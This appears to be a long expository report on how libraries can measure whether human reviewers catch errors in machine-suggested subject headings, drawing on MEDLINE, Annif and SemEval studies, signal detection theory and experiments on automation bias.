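The Library of Congress's four labels (acceptable, too broad, too narrow and wrong) show a developer what to fix, unlike a scale from bad to good. They also separate a heading that is slightly off from one on another subject, which an exact comparison with the catalog record cannot do. There is no separate label for a good heading that differs from the one in the record, but catalogers presumably called those acceptable.

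How the scale defines a good term can change which program looks best. The language models that Kähler and colleagues tested trailed on F1, but subject librarians rated them highest on a scale from 0 (false) to 3 (very useful). The librarians judged usefulness by how well a term would work as a search for the document, whether or not the cataloging rules allowed it. The language models' share of "very useful" terms was only marginally larger than the other programs'. They led mostly because they had more terms in the two middle grades and fewer false ones. A library that accepted only "very useful" terms would have seen little difference between the programs.

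### Effect on searching

Subject terms exist to help people find documents, so the most direct test of an error is whether it makes a search worse. Golub (2020), in *Evaluation of automatic subject indexing*, suggests taking a collection of about 10,000 documents and indexing some or all of them by each method under comparison. Users then carry out several searches, which should include an extensive one, such as a student might do for an essay, and one for a single fact, where subject terms probably matter less. They rate the relevance of each document they find from 0 to 4. Researchers then examine the cases where one method found a relevant document and another did not.

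Under this standard, two different terms are equally good if they bring the same readers to the document. But testing this is expensive, and a search can fail because the user worded it badly. Suominen and colleagues left this kind of test out of their evaluations because too many other things affect the results of Finland's national search service. The test is also too imprecise to judge one reviewer's decision on one term, and is better suited to ranking errors by seriousness. For the "Tackling Metastasis" editorial, a researcher could list a few searches that should find it and run them on the record with and without each correction.

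### How the standard changed the result of a competition

In SemEval-2025 Task 5, the competition to index records from Germany's national library for science and technology, the organizers used two standards. They first ranked the systems by how many of the library's existing terms each one found, averaging recall over lists of 5 to 50 suggestions. Annif, the Finnish toolkit, came first and the German National Library's system fourth. Then the library's subject specialists judged the top 20 suggestions from each system on 122 records, marking them correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or incorrect. By that standard the German system came first and Annif fourth. D'Souza and colleagues give these scores for the first five suggestions:

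| Standard | German system: precision | German system: recall | Annif: precision | Annif: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library's existing records | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Experts, counting only "correct" | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Experts, also counting "technically correct" | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Both systems had much lower precision when judged against the existing records than when judged by the experts. If the first two precision figures for the German system applied to the same records, more than a third of the suggestions counted as wrong against the existing records would have been right. The comparison is rough because the experts saw 122 records, while the full test set described in *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) had 27,986.

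Recall fell, by contrast, because the organizers added newly discovered correct terms to the list of terms each record should have had, so each system's first five suggestions covered a smaller share of that list. Relying on existing records can therefore exaggerate how many wrong terms software produces while hiding some of the terms it misses.

Part of the change in ranking came from the length of the lists rather than from the experts. Kluge and Kähler (2025) explain in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* that their system returned only about 18 terms per record, so it gained nothing from being allowed up to 50. It ranked third rather than fourth by F1 on the first five suggestions. They attribute its success with the experts to not having trained it on the library's records. Some of its terms described a document well but did not follow the library's formal rules, and these scored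 nothing against the records.

The two standards do not always conflict. At a later competition, which used the same kind of records but put more emphasis on efficient computing, Annif came first both by score and in the experts' judgment, according to *Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task* (2025). A library cannot know in advance whether the two standards will agree, so it should at least have experts check a sample before it treats every departure from the record as a mistake.

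### A coding scheme for reviewed records

For a study of reviewers, the most practical approach is to combine a small panel with a few clearly defined labels. The researcher makes one list for each document, containing the software's suggestions, the terms in the reviewer's finished record, and the terms chosen by someone who indexed the document without seeing either. Two judges get the list in random order, without being told where each term came from, along with the full text and the library's written indexing rules. They add any needed term missing from the list. The researcher looks up what the reviewer did with each term only after the judges have classified all of them.

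| Label | When it applies | Example for the editorial | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The record has a term for something the document does not discuss, or discusses too briefly for the library's rules | *Football* | One error |
| Missing | The rules call for a subject, and the record has no term for it | Nothing on cancer or its spread | One error |
| Imprecise | The term is true of the document, but the vocabulary has a better one for the same subject | *Neoplasms* instead of *Neoplasm Metastasis* | One error |
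| Merely different | The rules allow the term but do not require it | *Biomedical Research*, if one indexer would add it and another would not | No error |

The labels draw on a list of indexing errors that the information scientist F. W. Lancaster compiled and Golub and colleagues reproduce. He distinguished plainly incorrect terms, omissions of important subjects, terms at the wrong level of detail, and term lists that are too long or too short for the library's policy. The last error has no separate label because the judges apply the policy when they decide whether a term is needed, allowed or out of place.

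An imprecise term needs its own label, partly so that it isn't counted as two errors. If terms are compared exactly, *Neoplasms* counts as a wrong term and *Neoplasm Metastasis* as a missing one, although the indexer made only one mistake. Judges should also note why the term falls short, for example because it is too broad, too narrow or lacks a region. The Swedish librarians ended up with an 11-point scale for this, which is probably more detailed than most studies need, but it showed that 21 percent of the software's suggestions came from the wrong discipline.

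It can be hard to tell an imprecise term from a wrong one. A simple test is whether the term, read literally, is true of at least part of the document. *Neoplasms* is true of an editorial on metastasis, so it is at worst imprecise. One of the Swedish books dealt with payment for digital health services, and the software suggested a class for the financial management of health services. A student accepted the suggestion, but the librarians rejected it because the book was about national health budgets, not the finances of any one institution, which makes the suggestion wrong by this test.

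Judges will disagree too, and the study should report how often they disagreed before they discussed their answers. A third judge can settle most disputes. If good arguments remain on both sides, the term belongs under "merely different", since it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for a choice that experts cannot agree on. This lowers the error count, so it is worth publishing a second count that treats every disputed term as an error. The SemEval organizers similarly reported results with and without the "technically correct" terms, and the top system's precision differed by 21 percentage points.

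Reviewers can provide useful evidence by giving a reason when they reject a suggestion. *Sisällönkuvailun ammattilaisten kokemuksia Finto AI:n käytöstä* (Anttila, Forsén and colleagues, 2021), a report on professional indexers' experience with the Finnish national library's suggestion service, describes a trial in which the indexers did this. A reviewer who removes a term because another term already covers it has not caught an error, but the log records the same click as if they had.

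If a reviewer removes a term that is different but not wrong, the removal should count toward the false alarm rate, not the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct machine output that reviewers change unnecessarily or for the worse. Such removals are best listed separately from deletions of needed terms, because they waste a little time but don't make the record worse.

Labeling the differences between two indexers' records separates errors from mere differences, which a consistency score doesn't do. Suppose indexers A and B assign three of the same terms to an item, then A adds two others and B adds one. If A's two extra terms are wrong and B's is needed, A's record contains three errors, counting the omission. If all three extra terms are merely different, it contains none. Hooper's measure of consistency is 0.50 in both cases.

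## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can study reviewers' catch rates and false alarm rates in three main ways. They can examine edit logs, which show what the software suggested and what the reviewer did, but not who was right. They can use blind indexing, in which an expert indexes a document without seeing the suggestions, to help establish which terms the record should have had. They can also plant errors, which avoids much of that work because they already know where the planted errors are.

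The catch rate does not account for false alarms, in which reviewers reject correct headings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding things that human oversight can achieve: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either the person or the system would alone. Reviewers can only achieve the third if they leave good output as it is. A cataloger who corrects every error but also deletes a needed term from every correct record may make the catalog worse.

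### Reading edit logs

When a curator changes the terms on a MEDLINE record, the public record shows only a new modification date. To identify the changes themselves, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026), in *Characterizing curation*, saved copies of every record added over five days to PubMed, the public database that includes MEDLINE, and then repeatedly downloaded the same records. Their scripts found records whose indexing-method label had changed and listed the added and removed terms. They presented the results in June 2026 as the first public change log of PubMed indexing.

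Of the 25,439 records followed, 1,084 went from "Automated" to "Curated", and the terms changed in 23 percent of those, or about 249. Another 110 went from automated to human indexing, and the terms changed in all of them. The curated records make up about 4 percent of the total, far less than the third that NLM has said its curators review. The two figures are shares of different totals, though, because PubMed also contains records that MEDLINE does not index.

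The terms stayed the same in about 835 curated records. The log is equally consistent with the software having indexed these records well and with the curators having missed errors in many of them.

The 110 records don't necessarily show that people find more errors when they index an article themselves. NLM may have sent those articles for human indexing because their terms were obviously bad. Indexers working separately also often produce different lists, as Tang's comparison of three university libraries showed, so someone indexing an article with a dozen terms would probably change something even if the software had made no mistakes.

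Medicine has similar logs, and they are just as hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers software that drafts a doctor's notes by listening to the consultation. In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors typically changed 9 percent of the words, and they left 143 notes unedited. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent. The first may be careless or may see patients whose visits the software summarizes well, while the second may be correcting serious mistakes or may just prefer a different style. Specialty seems to matter too, since doctors typically changed 8.3 percent of the words in family practice notes and 34.4 percent in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) notes.

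### How often the software is wrong

To interpret an edit rate, a researcher needs to know how many records contained errors before review. The best outside evidence for MEDLINE comes from *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, a 2025 paper by four librarians (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues). They drew 50 English-language records at random from each of 20 days in February and March 2023, which left 998 after they removed two duplicates.

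Two screeners separately read each record's title and abstract and wrote down the main concepts before seeing the software's terms. They then decided whether the terms covered those concepts. If the screeners disagreed, two of the librarians decided without knowing who had given which answer. The team excluded 287 records because they contained too little information or fell outside clinical health sciences. One of these was an article called "Blue as an Orange", which had no abstract. That left 711 records.

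| Finding | Records | Share of the 711 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms adequately represented the main concepts | 377 | 53.0% |
| Terms had at least one deficiency | 334 | 47.0% |
| – No term for a significant concept | 307 | 43.2% |
| – A general term where MeSH had a more precise one | 68 | 9.6% |
| – A subheading attached to the wrong heading | 17 | 2.4% |

Some records had more than one deficiency, so the last three rows add up to more than 334. Missing concepts were by far the most common problem. For example, a Canadian study of flu vaccination after cardiovascular events had terms for influenza, vaccination and *Seasons*, but none for cardiovascular disease.

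The true share of faulty records could be higher or lower than 47 percent. The team did not systematically count irrelevant terms, such as *Copper* on an article that probably abbreviated "chronic urticaria" to "CU", so a record that covered the main concepts could pass even with an absurd term. But the screeners were not trained indexers and did not apply NLM's rules, so they may have expected terms that the rules would leave out. They also did not agree on a list of concepts before looking at the software's terms.

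This study measured the software's errors, not those that reviewers missed. Its sample contained only records labeled "Automated", which excluded everything a curator had reviewed. The newest records were more than three weeks old when the team drew the sample, and curators generally finish within two weeks, so curators would probably never see most of these records. The software may make more errors on the records that curators do see, since NLM selects many of them from areas where it expects problems.

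The study also tested the older program, MTIA, which National Library of Medicine staff had tuned to avoid wrong terms even if it left out some good ones. Its successor, MTIX, finds many more of the right terms, so the share of records lacking an important concept has probably fallen. A repeat of the study should show by how much. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, the conference talk from June 2026, announced a large random sample of MTIX records and an improved method in which screeners agree on the concepts before comparing them with the terms. The abstract listed the results as forthcoming.

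MTIX's published accuracy cannot replace such a study. If mismatches were spread at random, a precision of 76 percent and about 13 terms per article would mean that about 97 percent of records had at least one mismatch with a human indexer's terms. Many of these mismatches would be harmless differences of opinion.

### Why an edit rate does not give a catch rate

Reviewers change some records because they have found an error and others without good reason. The edit rate, E, combines the two:

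E = p·c + (1 − p)·f

Here p is the share of reviewed records that contain errors, c is the catch rate, and f is the false alarm rate, all counted by record. To find the catch rate, rearrange the equation:

c = [E − (1 − p)·f] / p

In the MEDLINE change log, curators edited 23 percent of the records they reviewed. Suppose they needlessly alter 5 percent of sound records (the false alarm rate). If 25 percent of the records they review contain errors, the catch rate is (0.23 − 0.75 × 0.05) / 0.25, or 77 percent. If 47 percent contain errors, it is (0.23 − 0.53 × 0.05) / 0.47, or 43 percent. The edit rate alone therefore doesn't determine the catch rate. The table shows how the catch rate changes with the false alarm rate.

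| Assumed false alarm rate | Catch rate if 25% of records are faulty | Catch rate if 47% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 49% |
| 5% | 77% | 43% |
| 10% | 62% | 38% |

The 47 percent comes from an older program and from records nobody had reviewed, and the 25 percent is a lower number for comparison, so none of these figures estimates how well NLM's curators do.

Curators who couldn't tell faulty records from sound ones could have produced the same change log. If they changed 23 percent of each, the edit rate would be 23 percent whatever the share of faulty records, p.

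An edit rate can still set an upper limit on the catch rate. Reviewers cannot have corrected more faulty records than they changed, so the catch rate cannot be higher than E / p. If an audit found that 47 percent of the records sent to curators were faulty, an edit rate of 23 percent would mean that the curators had caught at most 49 percent of the faulty records. Because this is only an upper limit, a library that knows just these two numbers can sometimes show that its review is failing but cannot confirm that it is working.

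To measure the catch rate, experts need to check samples of both the changed and the unchanged records, using the saved machine terms. In a hypothetical check of the 1,084 curated records, experts conclude that 220 of the 249 changed records had contained errors, which the curators fixed, and the other 29 had been fine. They also find errors in 20 percent of a sample of the 835 unchanged records, which suggests that about 167 faulty records got through. The curators would then have caught 220 of about 387 faulty records, or 57 percent, and altered 29 of about 697 sound ones, or 4 percent. Most of the work is checking the unchanged records, which an edit log does not single out for review.

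### Comparing reviewed records with blind indexing

Experts who check a reviewed record may be swayed by the terms already in it. To avoid this, the library uses blind indexing: it gives a random sample of documents that have been through normal review to other indexers, who see neither the suggestions nor the finished records. Judges then classify all the terms using the coding scheme described earlier. The reviewer missed an error if the judges decide that a suggestion still in the reviewed record was wrong, or that the document needed a term that neither the software nor the reviewer supplied.

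The blind indexer's list shows how well people do without the software, though it isn't a definitive list of the correct terms. Suppose the software leaves out 100 needed terms and reviewers add 40 of them. How poor that result is depends on how many of those terms blind indexers include for the same documents. If they include 70, people do much better on these terms without the suggestions than when reviewing them. If they include only 42, the terms were hard to think of, and seeing the suggestions made little difference.

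*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 notes drafted by a language model. The auditors found six omissions and one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. They then checked the notes that six emergency doctors had written by hand for the cases with omissions. In 21 of these 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item as the model. Without this comparison, the omissions would have looked peculiar to the software.

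The study treats this as a sign that the omitted items were not very important. That may be right, but doctors can also overlook the same important item. Likewise, if people and software both leave out the term for a drug, searchers who rely on that term will miss the article. Blind indexing can show whether only the machine left out a term, but judges still have to decide whether the omission matters.

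Blind indexers should come from the same staff as the reviewers, work from the same text and have a similar amount of time. If the blind indexers are more experienced or less rushed, the comparison will make review look worse than it is. Someone also has to make sure they stay blind. MEDLINE and ZBW both publish machine-assigned terms before a person reviews them, so an indexer who searches for the article could see the terms by accident.

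The main drawback is the amount of work, because every document needs a second complete indexing and then a panel to judge the differences. Rare errors take even more work to study. If a serious kind of error affects one record in 100, a library would have to index 1,000 documents twice to find about ten examples.

MEDLINE still lacks a study of this kind for its reviewers. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* covers 64 publications and reports what curators review and what they find difficult, but gives no catch rate. Someone could measure one by applying Amar-Zifkin and colleagues' procedure to curated records, if they had saved copies of the terms from before curation.

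### Planting known errors

A researcher can insert errors into the software's suggestions rather than wait for the software to make them. This allows the researcher to study errors that are rare in practice and to give several reviewers the same error.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues used this approach with 20 primary care doctors. The doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. Yet 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

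Edit logs can also overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The doctors edited 55 to 65 percent of the faulty drafts but properly corrected the error in only 25 to 35 percent. Counting every edit to a faulty draft as a catch would have roughly doubled their apparent catch rate. Libraries should therefore check whether a reviewer fixed the planted error, not just whether the record changed.

A test also needs plenty of records without errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why, though its reviewers were five language models rather than people. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements, and the evidence of the error was always available. The models caught 99.3 percent of the errors when they saw only the recommendation and the evidence, and all of them when they also saw a detailed account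 of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly made. A test with only faulty items would have made the models look excellent. But one model wrongly rejected 58 percent of the correct recommendations without the account, and 96 percent with the most detailed version. The account made little difference to the two most advanced models.

Chen and colleagues also asked for a reason with each rejection, and in 98 percent of catches the reason given was the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Libraries could do the same with a short menu of reasons. Without them, a reviewer who deletes terms freely would get credit for planted errors removed by luck.

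The planted errors should resemble the ones the software makes. A heading like *Football* on a cancer editorial is too easy to spot, and a test full of such errors would make reviewers look better than they are. One way to get realistic errors is to collect those that experts found in past audits and plant them on similar documents, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The right mix depends on the program. Based on the MTIA study, it would be mostly missing concepts, with some imprecise terms and a few badly attached subheadings.

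The researcher plants an omission by deleting a correct term from the suggestions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that omissions may be especially hard to find. A library that plants only wrong terms, because they are easier to insert and score, may therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

Ideally, every document should appear in two versions, one faulty and one sound, with different reviewers seeing each, so that the sound documents are no easier or harder than the faulty ones. Experts also need to check the supposedly sound versions before the test, because the software will have made mistakes of its own. Otherwise, the test will count a reviewer's correction of a real error as a false alarm.

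Reviewers should use their normal screen and do the same work as on any other day. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They measured how often people left wrong figures in place and how often people changed correct ones. People accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply a correction. A library test in which reviewers only flag bad terms could therefore overstate how many they would fix in practice.

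If one record in five contains an obvious planted error, reviewers will soon become suspicious and may look harder than usual. A lower rate is more realistic but requires a longer test. With 200 faulty records, a catch rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 20 faulty records, the margin is about 21 points, so a test of that size is a poor measure of one reviewer.

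### Telling skill from suspicion

Reviewers can catch more errors by getting better at recognizing them or simply by changing more records. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity (how well someone can detect errors) from response bias (how readily that person reports one). *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory in two online experiments in which people checked information that AI had extracted.

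The theory assumes that each record arouses some level of suspicion in a reviewer. Faulty records usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look plausible and some good terms look odd. The reviewer changes a record when suspicion passes a level called the decision threshold. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the suspicion levels for each group form a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. The distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty records from sound ones.

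Take a test with 1,000 records, 200 of which contain a planted error. A reviewer corrects 120 of the faulty records and alters 40 of the 800 sound ones, giving a catch rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. To calculate d′, convert each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve to its left:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9

The threshold uses the same two z-scores:

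Threshold = −½ × [z(0.60) + z(0.05)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.64) ≈ 0.70

A threshold of 0 lies halfway between the centers of the two curves. This reviewer's threshold is above 0, so they change a record only when they fairly strongly suspect an error. The table compares this reviewer, labeled A, with two others who take the same test.

| Reviewer | Faulty records corrected (of 200) | Sound records altered (of 800) | d′ | Threshold |
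|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 (60%) | 40 (5%) | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 160 (80%) | 116 (14.5%) | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| C | 160 (80%) | 40 (5%) | 2.5 | 0.40 |

Reviewers B and C have the same catch rate, but only C is better than A at telling good records from bad. B is just more willing to make changes, and so corrects 40 more faulty records than A but also alters 76 more sound ones. This may be worthwhile if most of B's unnecessary changes add harmless extra terms, but not if B deletes terms that searchers need. A library might get A to catch more errors by encouraging A to be less hesitant, but to match C, A would have to get better at recognizing errors, perhaps through training or access to the full text.

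Overall accuracy can hide such differences. A leaves 880 of the 1,000 records in the right state, or 88 percent. Approving everything unread would score 80 percent, because 800 records were sound to begin with. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation were about as accurate overall as those who did not, but they needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Those with more knowledge of the task were better at recognizing themes, but they needed no more or less evidence than others to decide that one was present. The experiment measured how well people found themes, not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

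Keeping or removing a suggested term is a yes-or-no choice, so a researcher can calculate d′ for wrong terms directly. Adding missing terms is harder to score, because a reviewer could add any term in the vocabulary. A researcher can treat each record as one decision and count how often reviewers restore a deleted term and how often they add an unnecessary term to a complete record. Rates of 0 and 100 percent are also a problem, because they have no finite z-score. A common fix is to move the count by half a record, so that 20 catches out of 20 become 19.5. Since d′ depends on assumptions about bell curves, a study should also publish the four underlying counts.

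### Consent, side effects and cleaning up

Planting errors means deceiving colleagues, at least briefly. A library can warn reviewers that some suggestions over the next few months will contain deliberate errors, without saying which ones. The warning will probably make them more careful for a while, but the effect should be smaller if the test is long and the errors are few. Warning reviewers is fairer than testing them secretly, and staff who discover a secret test may never fully trust the software or their managers again.

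The library should also promise not to use individual results to judge performance. Otherwise, reviewers have a reason to change anything even slightly doubtful, and the results will reflect their fear of being caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including that people can override a system without harming their careers and that their training includes cases known to be wrong. Planted errors can serve as that training if, after the test, the library shows reviewers what they missed.

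Planting errors can change how reviewers treat genuine suggestions. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, because they expected early impressions to influence later corrections. A library should therefore avoid putting its planted errors at the start. It should also compare false alarm rates before, during and after the test, since reviewers who have learned to distrust the software may keep rejecting good terms.

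Readers also need protection from the planted errors. This is easier when a person must approve every suggestion, because the library can hold back each test record until it has removed any planted errors the reviewer missed. In MEDLINE, the software's terms become public before a curator sees them, so a planted error could, for up to about two weeks, hide an article from people gathering evidence on a treatment. A test there should use a private copy of the system.

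Removing the planted errors requires a complete list of them and the original terms, made before the test begins. After each review, a program can restore the correct terms while keeping the reviewer's other changes. Someone who did not run the test should then check the list against the catalog. If a planted error becomes public, correcting the library's own record may not be enough, because other libraries and search services may have copied it. In MEDLINE, the only sign of the correction would be a new modification date, so the library should send them a list of the affected records.

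Planted errors could also end up in the software's training data. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues warn that irrelevant terms will become more frequent if machine-indexed records form the basis for future indexing. A planted error that a reviewer has approved is particularly dangerous because it looks like a human decision. The National Library of Medicine introduced its indexing-method labels partly so that people who train software could tell human indexing from machine indexing, but the "Curated" label would make an overlooked planted error look more reliable. Test records should therefore carry a separate mark that keeps them out of training data, and the library should exclude reviewers' decisions on planted errors from its acceptance rates.

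## Testing reviewers for automation bias

A high acceptance rate can result from good software or from reviewers deferring to it. Suppose reviewers at two libraries keep 80 of every 100 suggestions. At the first library, 80 are right, and the reviewers keep exactly those. At the second, 50 are right, and the reviewers keep those 50 plus 30 wrong ones.

A panel of experts could tell these libraries apart by checking the suggestions, but the second library's reviewers might have chosen the same 30 wrong terms without any software. Measuring automation bias therefore requires some people to work without suggestions.

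### What NLM's indexers did with suggestions

Indexers at the National Library of Medicine (NLM) used 70 to 80 percent of the top-ten recommendations, a far higher share than in an earlier trial. NLM's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) describes how ten volunteers each indexed a journal issue with a list of suggestions one click away. The software suggested 7,216 headings for 272 articles, and 2,099 of them (29 percent) ended up in the records.

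Much of this gap comes from the length of the lists. The trial's software suggested about 27 headings per article, but the finished records had about 14. Even if every heading in those records had come from the list, the indexers would have used just 53 percent of the suggestions. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of suggestions shown.

Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017) report in *12 years on* that the software's precision also doubled, from 0.30 in 2007 to 0.60 in 2014. Indexers opened the suggestions for 16 percent of articles in 2002 and 62 percent in 2014. Demner-Fushman and Mork (2016) say in *NLM Medical Text Indexer* that indexers' confidence rose along with precision, as we would expect if indexers used the suggestions more because the suggestions had improved.

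The precision figures come from comparing the suggestions with the indexers' own records, and many of those indexers had seen the suggestions. Whenever an indexer keeps a doubtful term out of deference, the software's measured precision goes up. Mork and colleagues consider the comparison unbiased because they excluded records that began as machine drafts and because indexers were free to ignore the suggestions, but a suggestion can still influence someone who is free to ignore it.

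They also argue that contract indexers, who were paid by the article, would have stopped opening the suggestions if they were not useful. That is probably true, but a list that saves typing is useful to someone paid by the article even if it makes the indexing slightly worse.

The BioASQ competition offers a rough check on how much the indexers copied. Entrants try to predict which terms NLM's indexers will assign to new articles. The indexers saw suggestions from NLM's software but not from the other programs, so if they had mostly copied, NLM's software should have been very hard to beat. Yet in 2014 the winning programs had F1 scores of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.63 in the three rounds, while NLM's scored 0.58, 0.58 and 0.59. This is evidence against wholesale copying but not against a milder influence, and it is weaker if the winners used NLM's suggestions as an input.

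Averages also hide large differences between indexers. Gay (2005), in *MTI Usage*, found that some indexers never opened the suggestions, while one opened them about 380 times a week. The mean was 35 times a week, but the median was about six.

*User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System*, by Ruiz and Aronson, reports a survey that 48 of NLM's 127 indexers answered in 2007. The survey confirmed that novices used MTI's suggestions most, and several indexers turned to them for unfamiliar subjects. Mork and colleagues explain that the experienced indexers who ignored the suggestions could work faster without them. The people who relied most on the suggestions were therefore often the least able to judge them.

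Three-quarters of the respondents lacked confidence in the suggestions, yet more than half used them every day. Of the 28 who used them for at least half of their articles, 12 agreed that the suggestions encouraged them to add extraneous terms, and eight disagreed. Some supervisors checked the software's list to see whether their indexers were relying on it too heavily. These answers suggest that the software influenced some indexers, but a survey cannot show by how much.

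The 2002 trial also produced some evidence of independent judgment. *The NLM Indexing Initiative's Medical Text Indexer* (Aronson, Mork and colleagues, 2004) reports that indexers rated 809 suggestions they had rejected and called 32 percent of them closely related to the article. An indexer who approved anything plausible would probably have kept those. The indexers also said the list had given them a new idea for only 5 percent of the articles. But one wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed."

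In the trial, which NLM called an experiment, all ten indexers had suggestions for every article, so their work could not be compared with indexing done without suggestions. The scoping review *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* mentions no experiment that randomly assigned indexers to work with or without suggestions. Another library may have run one, but the evidence from NLM, the largest user of such software, does not measure automation bias.

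### Thesis records and surveys of catalogers

Suominen and colleagues used the decisions that the University of Jyväskylä stores for each thesis to calculate F1 scores, which measure how closely the suggestions matched the terms people chose. The match improved markedly when a new version replaced the first prototype in 2018, and a little more with later versions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the suggestions had become more acceptable.

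At least part of the closer match at Jyväskylä probably came from better software, though students and librarians could also have grown used to accepting suggestions. The newer versions generally scored better on test collections too, including theses published from 2010 to 2017. People indexed most of those theses before the university began showing suggestions in 2017, so deference cannot explain much of that improvement. The thesis records cannot show how much people deferred to the suggestions to begin with, because students saw suggestions under every version.

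Surveys of catalogers mostly ask what they think of the software. For *Bifurcation of Semi-Automated Subject Indexing Services* (2024), Hahn asked catalogers in October 2022 whether suggestions might be useful in their work if they could shape the service through feedback. Of the 68 who answered, 58 agreed. This is strong support for a service they can shape, but the question did not cover suggestions without that condition. The survey also recruited mainly from a community interested in new forms of catalog data. In an earlier study, *Cataloger acceptance and use of semiautomated subject recommendations*, Hahn had catalogers evaluate suggestions for use in their records and say how useful the suggestions were in general.

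Other catalogers dislike the idea. *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop*, an opinion piece, objects to turning catalogers into proofreaders for a machine and predicts that they will usually just approve its suggestions, but it offers no data on how they behave. A cataloger's opinion of the software doesn't show how carefully they check its suggestions, as seen in the NLM users who distrust it but use it regularly.

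### How suggestions can mislead a reviewer

Anchoring is the pull of a first proposal on a later judgment, whether the proposal came from a person or a machine. Daniels (2026), in *Leave the Judgment to Me*, gives an example from her work as a cataloger at Cornell. She had a book on conservation and Indigenous sovereignty in Myanmar, and much of the book concerns the creation of the Salween Peace Park. After exploring the text, she decided that the park was not its subject, because someone looking for information about the park would find little of use. She assigned nine headings and then tried a browser tool that suggests headings from a book's title, author, table of contents and abstract. The park was the first of its six suggestions.

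Daniels suspects that if she had started from the tool's list, she would have explored fewer options and her analysis would have been "too superficial". She is skeptical of AI cataloging and is guessing about one book, but her account helps show three ways suggestions could mislead a reviewer.

One possibility is that the reviewer skips the independent analysis. Daniels began by asking what the book was about. A reviewer who starts with the suggested headings is more likely to ask whether each one fits, and the heading for the park seems to fit because the book discusses the park at length. That reviewer may never ask the question that led Daniels to reject that heading.

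Suggestions can also make indexers less strict about which terms they accept. An indexer working alone has to think of a term and decide that it is worth adding, but a reviewer only has to find a suggested term defensible. The tool also suggested *Self-determination, National*, which Daniels had already considered and rejected because it is tied to nationalism, contrary to the approach the book describes. A hurried reviewer might keep it because the book is about self-determination. Benk and Miller found that people needed less evidence after seeing an AI's recommendation, which supports this explanation, although participants' overall accuracy hardly changed.

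Finally, a reviewer may not look for headings the software left out, because six plausible ones can seem like a complete set. Looking back, Daniels thought she should have given more consideration to *Autonomy*, which the tool had not suggested either. But she had passed over that heading before she saw any suggestions, so automation bias cannot explain the omission.

An experiment can partly distinguish these explanations. If reviewers skip their own analysis, they should spend less time with the text, keep more wrong terms and miss more needed ones. If they apply a lower standard to suggested terms, they should mainly keep more wrong ones, even if they read carefully. If they fail to look beyond the list, they may remove every wrong term and still leave out needed ones.

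### Experiments outside libraries

The experiment closest to subject indexing comes from education research. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts identify topics in school improvement plans written by Missouri principals. In the main part, the analysts read three passages from each of 12 plans and marked which of 13 topics appeared in each passage. They worked on some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and a warning to be skeptical because the suggestions might anchor their judgment.

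| Measure | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the language model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words analyzed per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The analysts agreed more with the model and with one another when they saw suggestions. The warning reduced the 19-point rise in agreement with the model by only about two points.

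The analysts also worked faster after the warning, which would be surprising if it had made them more careful. But they did the plans without suggestions first and those with a warning last, so they may just have become quicker with practice. A library experiment should randomize the order of the conditions.

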